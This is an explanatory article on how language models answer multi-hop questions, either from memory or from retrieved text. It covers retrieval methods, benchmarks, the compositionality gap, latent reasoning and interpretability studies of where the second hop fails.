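# Answering multi-hop questions from memory or from retrieved text: how each fails and how to choose between them

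## Multi-hop questions and the two sources of an answer

A multi-hop question is one whose answer requires combining two or more separate facts. Researchers use such questions to test whether a computer system can combine information as well as look it up. These systems are now mostly large language models, which learn to predict the next word by training on very large amounts of text. A language model can take the facts from its weights, the numbers set during training, or from text that a search retrieves and adds to the question. Each source leads to errors that the other would avoid, so someone has to choose which to rely on.

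Answering the question "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" requires knowing that Stevie Wonder sang the 1972 song and that his mother was the songwriter Lula Mae Hardaway. Each of these facts is a hop, so this is a two-hop question. Wonder is the bridge entity, the person, place or thing that links one hop to the next but isn't named in the question. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used nearly the same words as a sentence for models to complete.

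The meaning of "multi-hop" is not quite settled. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, call the notion of multiple hops somewhat abstract, and *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) counts the separate texts a reader needs rather than the inference steps. A biography of Wonder that mentioned both the song and Hardaway would supply two facts in one text.

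In a closed-book answer, the model receives only the question, so its facts must come from parametric memory, meaning whatever it can produce from its trained weights alone. In a retrieval-based answer, a search program called a retriever first picks passages from an outside collection, such as Wikipedia, and adds them to the prompt. The same model, with the same weights, produces both answers, which *TrustMargin* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes as G(q) and G(q, P), where G is the model, q the question and P the retrieved passages.

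A reply that names another woman as Wonder's mother is a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. The model can also hallucinate at the earlier step, for instance by naming the singer as Jeff Beck, whose trio released its own version of the song in 1973. A reply of "I don't know" is an abstention. Models also differ in how much of their reasoning they write down. In written reasoning, or chain of thought, the model writes "the singer is Stevie Wonder" before it names his mother. In latent reasoning, it combines the two facts inside the network and writes only the answer.

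### How each source supplies a fact

A model stores facts in its weights, but not as a table that anyone can read. It splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through layers that revise them. With a prompt such as "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", the list at the last token of the name often carries much of the information about Wonder. After the final layer, the model converts the list at the end of the prompt into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a probable token becomes the next word. If training has tied Wonder to Hardaway firmly enough, that word is "Lula". Yang and colleagues applied the same conversion to earlier layers, at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". They used the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" to measure how strongly the model had recalled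 the bridge entity without printing it. No step in generating an answer checks it against the world. Some token is always the most probable, and a wrong name can read as smoothly as the right one.

A retriever ranks perhaps millions of passages by how well they fit the question. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that researchers still use as a standard method, scores each passage by the words it shares with the question. Rare words count for more than common ones, so "Superstition" outweighs "mother". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. In a passage of average length, a word that occurs f times adds its rarity weight multiplied by f/(f + k), where k is a constant, usually between 1.2 and 2. With k at 1.5, one occurrence adds 40% of the maximum, three add 67% and ten add 87%. The formula also lowers the scores of long passages, since a long text contains more words of every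 kind.

Word matching can fail when the question and the passage use different words for the same thing. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* and a passage that calls Sauron a "villain". Their retriever ranks passages by similarity of meaning. One neural network turns the question into a vector of 768 numbers, and another does the same for each passage. A passage's score is the dot product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results. Training raises this score for passages that answer the question and lowers it for others. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the top 20 passages included the answer for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% with BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, by 68.8%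 to 63.2%, where the question writers had the passage in front of them and tended to reuse its words.

Hardaway is a hard case for either method. An encyclopedia entry that describes her as an American songwriter and the mother of Stevie Wonder shares little with the question except the word "mother", since the question never mentions Wonder. A passage about the song will rank high but leave out the mother. It helps with one hop, but it is not sufficient context, which is text that contains everything needed to answer the question. A passage about Beck's version would be a distractor, which is text that is on topic but doesn't support the right answer.

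Retrieval has its clearest advantage on questions about facts that were not in the model's training data. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three older models, each with about seven billion weights, on multi-hop questions about events in 2024, after the models' training data ended. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The models scored 28% to 33% from memory and 65% to 75% with retrieved text. The questions probably favored retrieval, though, because other language models had written each one from a single short stretch of text. One retrieved passage could therefore contain the facts needed for every hop.

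### How errors add up along a chain

Suppose a model gets any single hop right with probability p, and that errors on different hops are independent. It then gets a chain of k hops right with probability p^k. If p is 90%, two hops succeed 81% of the time, three hops 73% and four hops 66%. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) treat p^k as an upper limit, because the model must also work out which hops the question requires.

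These figures assume that errors at each hop are independent, which is only an approximation. A model that lacks one fact about an obscure person tends to lack others. Suppose half the questions concern famous people, with every hop right, and half concern obscure people, with each hop right 80% of the time. The average per hop is still 90%, but three-hop chains now succeed 76% of the time. Without the independence assumption, the three-hop success rate could be anywhere from 70%, if no two errors fall on the same question, to 90%, if they always fall together. Even that range assumes that a model that can produce each fact separately can also use it in the chain, and experiments on latent reasoning have found that it often can't.

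A wrong chain can also end in the right answer. One MuSiQue question asks what currency people use where Billy Giles died. The intended chain runs from Belfast to Northern Ireland to the pound sterling. A model that wrongly placed his death in Glasgow would still answer "pound sterling".

Shortcuts do the same thing more systematically. Trivedi and colleagues discuss a question that asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The bridge entity is Kurt Vonnegut, but a model can find the title without working out that he wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*, because the accompanying paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel. They write r for the probability of getting the last hop right without the earlier ones. Unlike p^k, r does not shrink as the chain gets longer. If the probability p of getting each hop right is 90% and r is 70%,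 working through the whole chain succeeds slightly more often than the shortcut at three hops (73% against 70%) and less often at four (66%). A high score on long questions is therefore weak evidence that a model found the intermediate facts, unless the test's builders kept r low.

### The test sets and the scores

Four test sets recur in this research, the oldest being HotpotQA and ComplexWebQuestions. To build HotpotQA, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and collected 112,779 questions intended to need both. Some questions involve a bridge entity. For example, to find the birth date of Radiohead's singer and songwriter, the model must first identify him as Thom Yorke. Others compare two things, such as how many basketball teams Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant each played for. In a sample of 100 questions, 42 needed a chain through a bridge entity.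 The model either receives the two right paragraphs mixed with eight distractors or has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Later analyses found that many of the questions can be answered using shortcuts.

2WikiMultihopQA is larger and more artificial. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated its 192,606 questions by filling templates with facts from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia. About 45% have the same form as the "Superstition" question, such as one about the founder of the company that distributed *La La Land*. Another 4% combine the two relations into one, so that the question contains no hint of the bridge entity. For example, a question might use "maternal grandfather" instead of "the mother's father". Every question comes with the chain of facts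 behind it, so a tester can check the path as well as the answer.

MuSiQue is designed to block shortcuts. Its questions are composed from single-hop ones. A trained model was run on each later question with the bridge entity blanked out, and the questions it could still answer too well were discarded, leaving only 26.5% of the later questions. The final dataset has 24,814 questions of two to four hops, each with 20 paragraphs. Each question also has an unanswerable twin, whose paragraphs lack the answer to one hop, so the correct response is to abstain. The dataset is still in use. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) evaluates on its 2,417 answerable validation questions, and *ConRAG* (2026) describes the same set.

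*The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions* (Talmor and Berant, 2018) introduced ComplexWebQuestions, a dataset of 34,689 questions. A program took simple queries to Freebase, a database of facts, and made them more complicated, then paid workers reworded the results. Of the questions, 45% are chains and 45% set two conditions at once. One asks which host city of the Euro 2012 football tournament is also the birthplace of the author of *Without End*. The search finds two candidate authors, one born in Cardiff and one in Lviv, and only Lviv was a host city. People working under a time limit got 63% of the questions right.

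Most studies score answers in two ways. Exact match gives one point if the answer is the same as the official one, or as an accepted variant of it, and otherwise nothing. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that appear in the official answer, with recall, the share of the official answer's words that the model produced:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

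If the official answer is "Lula Mae Hardaway" and the model writes "Lula Hardaway", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. Exact match gives zero, unless the shorter name is on the list of variants.

F1 can also be too generous. A question in 2WikiMultihopQA asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The answer is John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter. A model that stopped one hop short would name the father, the 6th Earl, and match five words out of six, for an F1 of 0.83. That is higher than the score for a correct but slightly shortened name. Neither measure separates a hallucination from an abstention, since a false name and "I don't know" both normally score zero. The version of MuSiQue that pairs questions with unanswerable twins is stricter. A model gets no credit for a pair if it misjudges whether the paragraphs suffice for either question.

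### The choice as a table

Source selection means deciding whether to rely on memory or on retrieved text for one question or one hop. How much it can help depends on how often the two sources fail on different questions. The invented numbers below are for 100 questions that a model has answered both ways.

| | Retrieval-based answer right | Retrieval-based answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed-book answer right** | 30 | 10 |
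| **Closed-book answer wrong** | 20 | 40 |

Memory alone scores 40 (30 + 10) and retrieval alone scores 50 (30 + 20). A perfect selector, which always picks the better of the two answers, would score 60 (30 + 10 + 20). Nobody can build one because it would need the official answers, but its score is the highest that choosing between the two sources could reach. On real questions, Xu and colleagues found that a perfect selector would score roughly 11 to 13 F1 points above the better single source.

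The choice between memory and retrieval matters on only 30 of the 100 questions, the 10 that only memory gets right and the 20 that only retrieval gets right. Choosing by coin toss on those 30 would give an overall score of 45 on average, below the 50 from always using retrieval. To beat 50, a selector has to choose correctly on more than two-thirds of the 30. Even a perfect selector would score only 60, because both sources get 40 questions wrong. Abstaining on those 40 wouldn't change its score, but it would spare the user up to 40 false answers.

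## Two remembered facts joined without written steps

A model may know both facts behind the "Superstition" question and still get the question wrong. In 2022, Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap. As *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) recounts, they tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. To measure the gap, a tester also puts each single-hop question to the model separately. The gap is the share of two-hop questions the model gets wrong, among those where it gets both single facts right:

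gap = (both facts right, two-hop answer wrong) / (both facts right)

Suppose a model knows both facts behind 60 of 100 questions but gets 36 of those 60 questions wrong when it has to join the facts. Its gap is 36 out of 60, or 60%. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* words the definition as a share of all examples, which would make the gap 36%, so figures from different papers aren't always comparable. Dividing by the 60 is more useful here because it separates a failure to join facts from a failure to know them.

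The gap persisted in models of up to 175 billion weights, the size of the largest GPT-3, as Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. Press and colleagues did narrow it by having the model write out sub-questions and answer them before the main question. Once the model has written "Who sang 'Superstition'?" and answered "Stevie Wonder", the bridge entity is in its context and only a one-hop question remains.

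In the experiments below, the model has to answer immediately, without writing out any steps, so if it joins the facts at all, it does so by latent reasoning.

### Testing without shortcuts

A correct answer without written steps doesn't prove that the model joined two facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended bridge is 1984, and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and her name must often appear near "United States" in training text, so a model could link the two without recalling any year. It could also ignore her name and answer "United States" because that is a good guess whenever a question asks for a country.

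To block the first shortcut, Yang and colleagues kept only questions whose first entity and answer never appeared in the same document. AI companies rarely publish their training data, so the team searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections instead. To block the second, they also gave each model the same question with the name removed ("in the year the person was born"). If the model got both versions right, they excluded the question for that model. They also excluded replies in which the model wrote down the bridge entity or listed several possible answers.

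The team gave the resulting 7,232 questions to 41 models. A model's score is the share of two-hop questions it gets right among those where it knows both facts, in effect 100% minus the compositionality gap. Without written steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4% and GPT-4o scored 7.6%. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it scored 92.8%, and there were almost no questions that it got right only without them. On a comparison set with nearly the same mix of question types but no protection against shortcuts, scores without written steps were about three times as high on average.

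Accuracy varied greatly with the type of bridge entity. GPT-4o scored 84.5% when the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located. It scored 5.7% when the bridge was a year, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores were similar, at 82.6% and 6.7%. When the models wrote out the steps, the type of bridge made much less difference.

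Years account for 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, and countries for only 166. The filter removed most country questions because people and places often appear in the same documents as facts about their countries. GPT-4o's 7.6% therefore mainly reflects its performance on years, and it would have scored much higher on a set with equal numbers of each type. The country score rests on a small sample, though. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well with countries because training text often presents facts about a country together, but they did not test this.

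They also checked the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues used. For 85% of them, the celebrity and the answer appeared together at least once in a single public text collection. GPT-3 could therefore have used the shortcut, though this doesn't show that it did. Any answers it got that way would have made the original gap look smaller than it was.

Some latent joining still appears under a strict check. OLMo 7B is a small model whose developers published all its training text in order, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that the first entity and the answer had never appeared together. They tested 557 versions of the model saved during training. For 110 questions, it could recall both facts at some point and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly at some stage, and for 12 of them it learned the single facts before it began to give the joined answer.

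### Teaching models facts that nobody has written about

Another way to exclude shortcuts is to make the facts up. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 chains about marriages and birthplaces. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then fine-tuned (further trained) four existing models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on these facts. The two facts in a chain appeared in separate examples, each in 30 wordings. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question with its answer, which gave the models plenty of practice at the task. They used the other 243 chains for testing.

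The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they performed at chance. The two models whose probabilities the team could examine gave the right city no higher probability than a city taken from another test question.

However, Llama 3 8B could answer some two-hop questions without written steps when the two facts appeared together, either in the same training document or in the prompt among facts about ten other chains. The model may be using a shortcut when the facts share a training document, because a document that mentions Russ and Showing close together lets it link them directly. The result with prompts matters more for choosing between memory and retrieval, since retrieval also puts facts in the prompt.

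A model can also join an invented fact to a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B small sets of invented facts, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then tested it on those facts, on related facts from its original training, such as who created Scala, and on two-hop questions that needed both. On average, the model got more than 99% of the invented facts right, about 65% of the real ones and about 20% of the two-hop questions. If the first two rates are independent, it knew both facts for roughly 64% of the questions and joined them about a third of the time. No training text could have linked an invented person to Scala's creator, so this is good evidence that latent joining exists, though not that it is reliable.

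The total failure with two invented facts is harder to interpret. Balesni and colleagues warn that it may come partly from the artificial setup, and later work supports them. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned three models of seven or eight billion parameters to replace a known fact with a new one, such as a different country of citizenship. The models repeated the new fact 97% to 100% of the time, but correctly answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions that depended on it, compared with 51% to 54% for the same chains with the original facts. A different training method, which changes how the network represents the bridge entity, raised the score for new facts to between 62% and 71%, so at least part of the weakness comes from how fine-tuning stores a fact.

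Ordinary training from scratch can produce the same weakness. Karmim and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on short biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. The models got about 97% of single facts right but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. For some of the people, the team then added training text that combined two hops. Text that left out the friend's name, as the test questions did, raised the score for those people to 54%, while text that included the name made no difference by itself. A mixture of formats raised their score to 76%. The score for everyone else stayed at 1% to 2%. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a general method of joining facts. The models had at most 774 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, so the result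 is weak evidence of what a much larger model could learn from more varied text.

### What newer models can do

The strongest models in these experiments date from 2024. In a test from January 2026, models did much better on facts they had learned in ordinary training. The first fact in each question is a number, such as a person's age at death or the atomic number of an element. That number is then used to find another fact, such as which US state was the 35th to join the union or who won a prize in a particular year. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The answer is radon, element 86, because Tesla died at 86. A three-hop question might continue from a state to its official flower, or from a prizewinner to a year of birth.

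Shortcuts are unlikely because few documents would mention Tesla's age at death and radon together. Always giving the most common answer scores less than 5%. However, the questions follow a limited number of templates, and scores depend on which facts the questions use. With a set of better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

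GPT-4, released in 2023, answered 9.7% of the original two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, answered 60% and 34% correctly. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

The newer models' higher scores depended partly on filler tokens, which are meaningless text placed between the question and the answer. In this case, the filler was the numbers from 1 to 300.

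| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4** | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

The numbers contain no information about the question, but the network processes each of them before it answers, which allows more computation. The model still writes no intermediate fact, so the reasoning remains latent. Repeating the question several times has a similar effect. The ability seems fairly new. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on a set of math problems, whereas earlier research had found no benefit for models released before 2024.

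In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) credit Greenblatt with discovering the effect in the leading commercial models, and they also found it in open-weight models. In one task, models had to give the last letter of the capital of an Indian state. Adding rows of dots raised accuracy from 61% to 70% for DeepSeek V3 and from 69% to 75% for Kimi K2. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which fits the idea that the model uses the extra positions to work on a question it has already read.

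The Gemini figures are harder to interpret because the model has no setting that turns reasoning off. The test therefore had to supply the beginning of its reply, show it 20 worked examples and count any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. This unusual format may have lowered Gemini's score. The model may also have sometimes reasoned in text that the service did not return, which would have raised its score. This second possibility looks less likely, because replies were limited to 20 tokens and Gemini failed at four hops, where hidden written steps should have helped most.

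Adding two remembered facts is easier than chaining them. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% right with filler when asked to add two remembered numbers, such as an element's atomic number and someone's age at death. Both tasks require two facts, but the model can look up the numbers in a sum in either order or at the same time, while in a chain it needs the first fact before it can look up the second. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in using one remembered fact to find another.

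A rough calculation supports this. If Gemini 3 Pro made each join correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors, it would correctly answer 36% of three-hop questions, which need two joins. It answered 34% correctly. The same calculation predicts 22% for four-hop questions, but its accuracy on those was near chance, so something besides independent errors must also limit longer chains.

Missing knowledge explains little of the failure in this test, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, the one model with a full set of comparisons. It got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason in writing. When it had to answer immediately, it did worse than Opus 4, which got 31% of two-hop questions right. Opus 4.5 also improved when the prompt included a table of possible answers for each hop. With the question and tables repeated, it got every two-hop and three-hop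 question right, and more than 75% of four-hop questions. That version is much easier than reading retrieved passages, since the model only has to match strings between tables.

Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could join more facts without written steps than earlier models could. In one group of questions, the answer is the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. In the shortest version, the inventor is the one Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra got this right in all 20 attempts, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 30%. Longer versions replace Belgrade with a description. When the question used "the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube", Astra got 70% right and Sol got none. When it also replaced the Danube with "the longest river flowing through Ulm", Astra got 62% and Sol 4%. When it then replaced Ulm with "Albert Einstein's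 birthplace", Astra got 20% and Sol got none.

If the letter count is one hop, these questions run from three hops to six, so Astra can do at four hops what no model managed in January. The evidence is thin, because it comes from 24 handwritten questions and a model might get some of them right without taking every step. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with any claim that language models can't join remembered facts without writing out the steps. They also show accuracy falling as the chain grows.

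### Where a wrong answer can come from

Most of these tests score only the final answer, so they can't show whether a model that knows two facts separately but gets the joined question wrong made up the bridge entity. If it gives a wrong name in reply to the "Superstition" question, it may have mistaken the singer, or it may have correctly identified Wonder and then failed to recall his mother's name.

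A wrong answer can be a clue to which step failed. In Shi's experiments, between 25% and 56% of the wrong answers to questions about newly taught facts were the bridge entity. For example, a model that had learned that someone was now a citizen of Japan would answer "Japan" when asked for that person's head of state, so it had found the right bridge but stopped there. Models also sometimes named the head of state of the person's old country, which is a real fact about an outdated bridge.

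Measurements inside the network point to failures after the first hop as well. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that small models trained from scratch formed the right bridge entity but failed at the second hop if that hop's fact had appeared in training only by itself. When models gave wrong answers to questions such as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, Brauer and colleagues could often read both numbers from the network's internal state, but not the sum. This result is only indirect evidence about chains, because addition needs no bridge entity.

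These tests don't rule out an invented bridge, because a model that correctly names the singer of "Superstition" when asked directly might still recall the wrong singer when the name is only a step toward another answer. But they do show that a wrong answer given immediately is poor evidence that the model lacks the facts. A system that treats every such error as missing knowledge will search for facts the model already has, when letting it write out the hops might be enough. Written hops also show where a chain went wrong, although the model can write a false fact at any of them.

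## Where the second step fails inside the network

A network runs its layers in a fixed order, and each layer has its own weights. If training stores a fact only in the early layers, later layers can't use it. This is one explanation for why a model that has learned two facts may fail to combine them.

Each layer has two main parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. A token's hidden state is the list of numbers that represents it after a given layer. Researchers can estimate where each hop happens by comparing hidden states across layers.

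### One query, layer by layer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied queries such as "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 of these queries from Wikidata and gave them to six openly available models with about 7 to 70 billion weights. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any query a model could answer without the song's title or without the words "the performer of". They then compared the queries a model got right with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

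The researchers used a technique called Patchscopes to find out what a hidden state contained. It copies the state into a second prompt of short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and so on), and the model then describes whatever the state represents. If the model writes about John Lennon, the state contained the bridge entity.

When Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable on average at around layer 8 of 40, at the last token of the title, and the answer at around layer 17, at the final word, "is". In the middle layers, attention carries information from the title to the final word. When Biran and colleagues blocked this connection for seven layers at a time, the model often stopped giving the right answer.

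The first hop usually looked much the same whether the model failed or succeeded. Across the six models, the bridge entity was readable in 41% to 78% of failed queries and 46% to 75% of successful ones. The difference was larger for the answer, which was readable in 33% to 65% of failed queries and 71% to 86% of successful ones.

The second hop may also fail because the first finishes too late. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared about three layers later in failed queries than in successful ones, which left fewer layers for the second hop. But the delay was smaller in three of the other models, and in the remaining two the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failed queries, so a late first hop can't explain every failure.

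### Feeding a later state back in

Biran and colleagues then tested whether the model could answer a failed query if some of its layers processed it again. Their method, back-patching, runs the same query twice. On the first run, they save a token's hidden state after a later layer, such as layer 20. On the second run, they replace the same token's state at an earlier layer, such as layer 8, with the saved one. Layers 9 to 20 then process the saved state a second time, using whatever facts their weights contain but no new information about the question.

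Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the failed queries, depending on the model and the token. This fits the idea that early layers contain facts that later layers lack.

However, a query counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. Someone using the model wouldn't know which pair to choose without already knowing the answer. Biran and colleagues say back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions and that written reasoning would work far better.

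### Replacing Texas with California

A researcher may be able to read the bridge entity in a hidden state even if the model doesn't use it. A stronger test is to change the bridge and see whether the answer changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this with the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin".

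They first built an easier-to-read imitation of the model, replacing its MLPs with 30 million features. Many features respond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. They then traced how the features affected one another and found a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. They also found signs of a shortcut alongside this path.

To check this path in the real model, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found using the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Claude then answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features instead, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. So Claude was using an internal representation of the state, at least for this prompt. They selected this example from their successes, though, and say their method gave satisfying insight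 for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) repeated the test on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. At layer 21, they changed which US state was represented at the city's token. The model then gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 trials with US cities. "Texas" was also readable at the prompt's final word from layer 23, but changing it there produced the new capital at most 8% of the time. For the Dallas prompt, the model answered "California", the new state, rather than its capital. The second hop apparently used the copy of "Texas" at "Dallas" and made little use of the copy at the final word.

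Gemma answered only 25 of the 46 US prompts correctly. In most of its errors, it stopped before the second hop. For example, it answered "Florida" when asked for the capital of the state containing Tampa.

### A fact that the upper layers never learned

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-layer model from scratch on made-up symbols so they could control which facts appeared together in training. They created 2,000 entities and 200 types of relation, which stood in for real relations such as "mother of", and gave each entity 20 random facts. The model learned all 40,000 individual facts.

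The model also trained on 273,600 two-hop questions, which used only 95% of the facts. These facts can be called practiced, because the model practiced combining them, and the other 2,000 unpracticed, because the model had seen them only on their own. Zhang and colleagues then tested the model on new questions with all four combinations of practiced and unpracticed hops.

The model learned to answer every test question that joined two practiced facts. It also got more than 80% right when only the first hop was unpracticed. But when the second hop was unpracticed, its accuracy stayed near zero, even after 3.5 million training steps.

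The "Superstition" question can illustrate their explanation. Suppose the link from Stevie Wonder to his mother is an unpracticed fact. A direct question about his mother includes Wonder's name in the input, so the lower layers can find Hardaway and the upper layers only have to turn that result into an output. In the two-hop question, the network doesn't identify Wonder until about layer 5. The upper layers would then have to find his mother, but training on the single fact never required them to learn how.

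Zhang and colleagues first ruled out the representation of the bridge entity as the cause of the failure. They replaced the entity's hidden state after layer 5 with the hidden state for the same entity taken from a different fact. Late in training, the model usually still answered correctly, even when the replacement came from an unpracticed fact. The network had therefore learned to represent an entity in much the same way regardless of which fact led to it.

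They then examined what the upper layers do with a single fact by trying to predict the final hidden state from the state after layer 5 with a linear map (multiplication by one fixed matrix). The prediction was almost perfect for single facts, as it should be if the answer is already present and only needs converting into an output. It was much less accurate for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still have to combine the bridge entity with the second relation.

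A second test makes it unlikely that the upper layers perform a lookup for single-fact questions, a possibility the good linear fit left open. Zhang and colleagues found that the model could still answer most single-fact questions when they blocked attention to the original entity in layers 6 to 8. Blocking attention to the bridge entity in the same layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero. Two-hop questions therefore required the upper layers to look up something new, which learning single facts had not trained them to do.

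The most direct evidence came from training layers 6 to 8 on the unpracticed facts. Zhang and colleagues fed each fact straight into layer 6 as a pair of hidden states for the entity and the relation. This substantially improved accuracy on the questions the model had been failing, even though the extra training included no two-hop questions about those facts.

### Running the same layers again

A looped network avoids this extra training by passing hidden states through the same layers more than once. In the 8-layer model, Zhang and colleagues gave layers 5 to 8 the same weights as layers 1 to 4, so any fact the lower half learned was also available in the upper half. For the "Superstition" question, the first pass could find Wonder, and the second could use the weights that answer the direct question to find his mother.

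| First hop | Second hop | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | 100% | 100% |
| Unpracticed | Practiced | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practiced | Unpracticed | Near 0% | 97% |
| Unpracticed | Unpracticed | Near 0% | 84% |

An appendix to the paper gives lower scores for the looped model, about 80% when only the first hop was unpracticed and 60% when both were. Both scores are still far above the near-zero accuracy on the hardest questions.

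Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, which compared an ordinary 8-layer model with a 4-layer model that ran its layers twice. Both could find the bridge entity in questions made from unpracticed facts, but only the looped model could complete the second hop. The looped model needed about 7,000 passes through the training data to learn this, or about 2,000 if it ran its layers four times per question.

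Looping only works if the second pass can use what the first one produces. The lower layers normally receive words, so they work best when the bridge entity's hidden state resembles the representation of an input word. Zhang and colleagues measured this resemblance by comparing the bridge entity's state after layer 5 with its state after layer 1 when the same entity was an input. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.81 in the looped model and about zero in the ordinary one.

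Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, found that looping doesn't always produce a good match. They divided 1,000 made-up entities into two groups with no facts connecting them, then trained a looped model on two-hop questions about only one group. It answered 71.1% of new questions about that group correctly, but only 8.3% of questions about the other. After the first pass, the model gave the right bridge entity a probability of nearly 100%, but the hidden state had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to that entity's input representation.

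When Fu and colleagues blended the two in roughly equal parts, accuracy on both groups rose to nearly 100% without further training, so the poor match was the main obstacle. The lower scores may also be partly due to the model's training data, which had only two practice questions per practiced fact, compared with about seven in the work by Zhang and colleagues.

Written reasoning makes the same conversion without changing the network, since a written name is an ordinary input that every layer can process. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model that learned to write out the bridge entity answered nearly 100% of questions correctly, even when both facts were unpracticed.

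### From toy models to deployed ones

A toy model can show that a cause is enough to produce a failure, but not how often that cause operates in a model trained on ordinary text. In the symbolic experiment, every entity was a single token and every fact had only one wording. Ordinary text contains well-known facts in many wordings and alongside many other facts, so a large model probably gets practice combining them. It may get little or no practice with obscure facts. If so, failures should be most common when the second hop depends on an obscure fact, but none of these experiments tests that prediction in a deployed model.

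Zhang and colleagues also tried looping with real facts from Wikidata, written in ordinary language. The looped models got 74% to 79% right when only the second hop was unpracticed, and 62% to 66% when both hops were. But they trained these models from scratch too, and chose closely connected facts to get enough two-hop questions for practice. They used 7.2 two-hop questions per fact, and cite a ratio of only about 0.5 for 2WikiMultihopQA.

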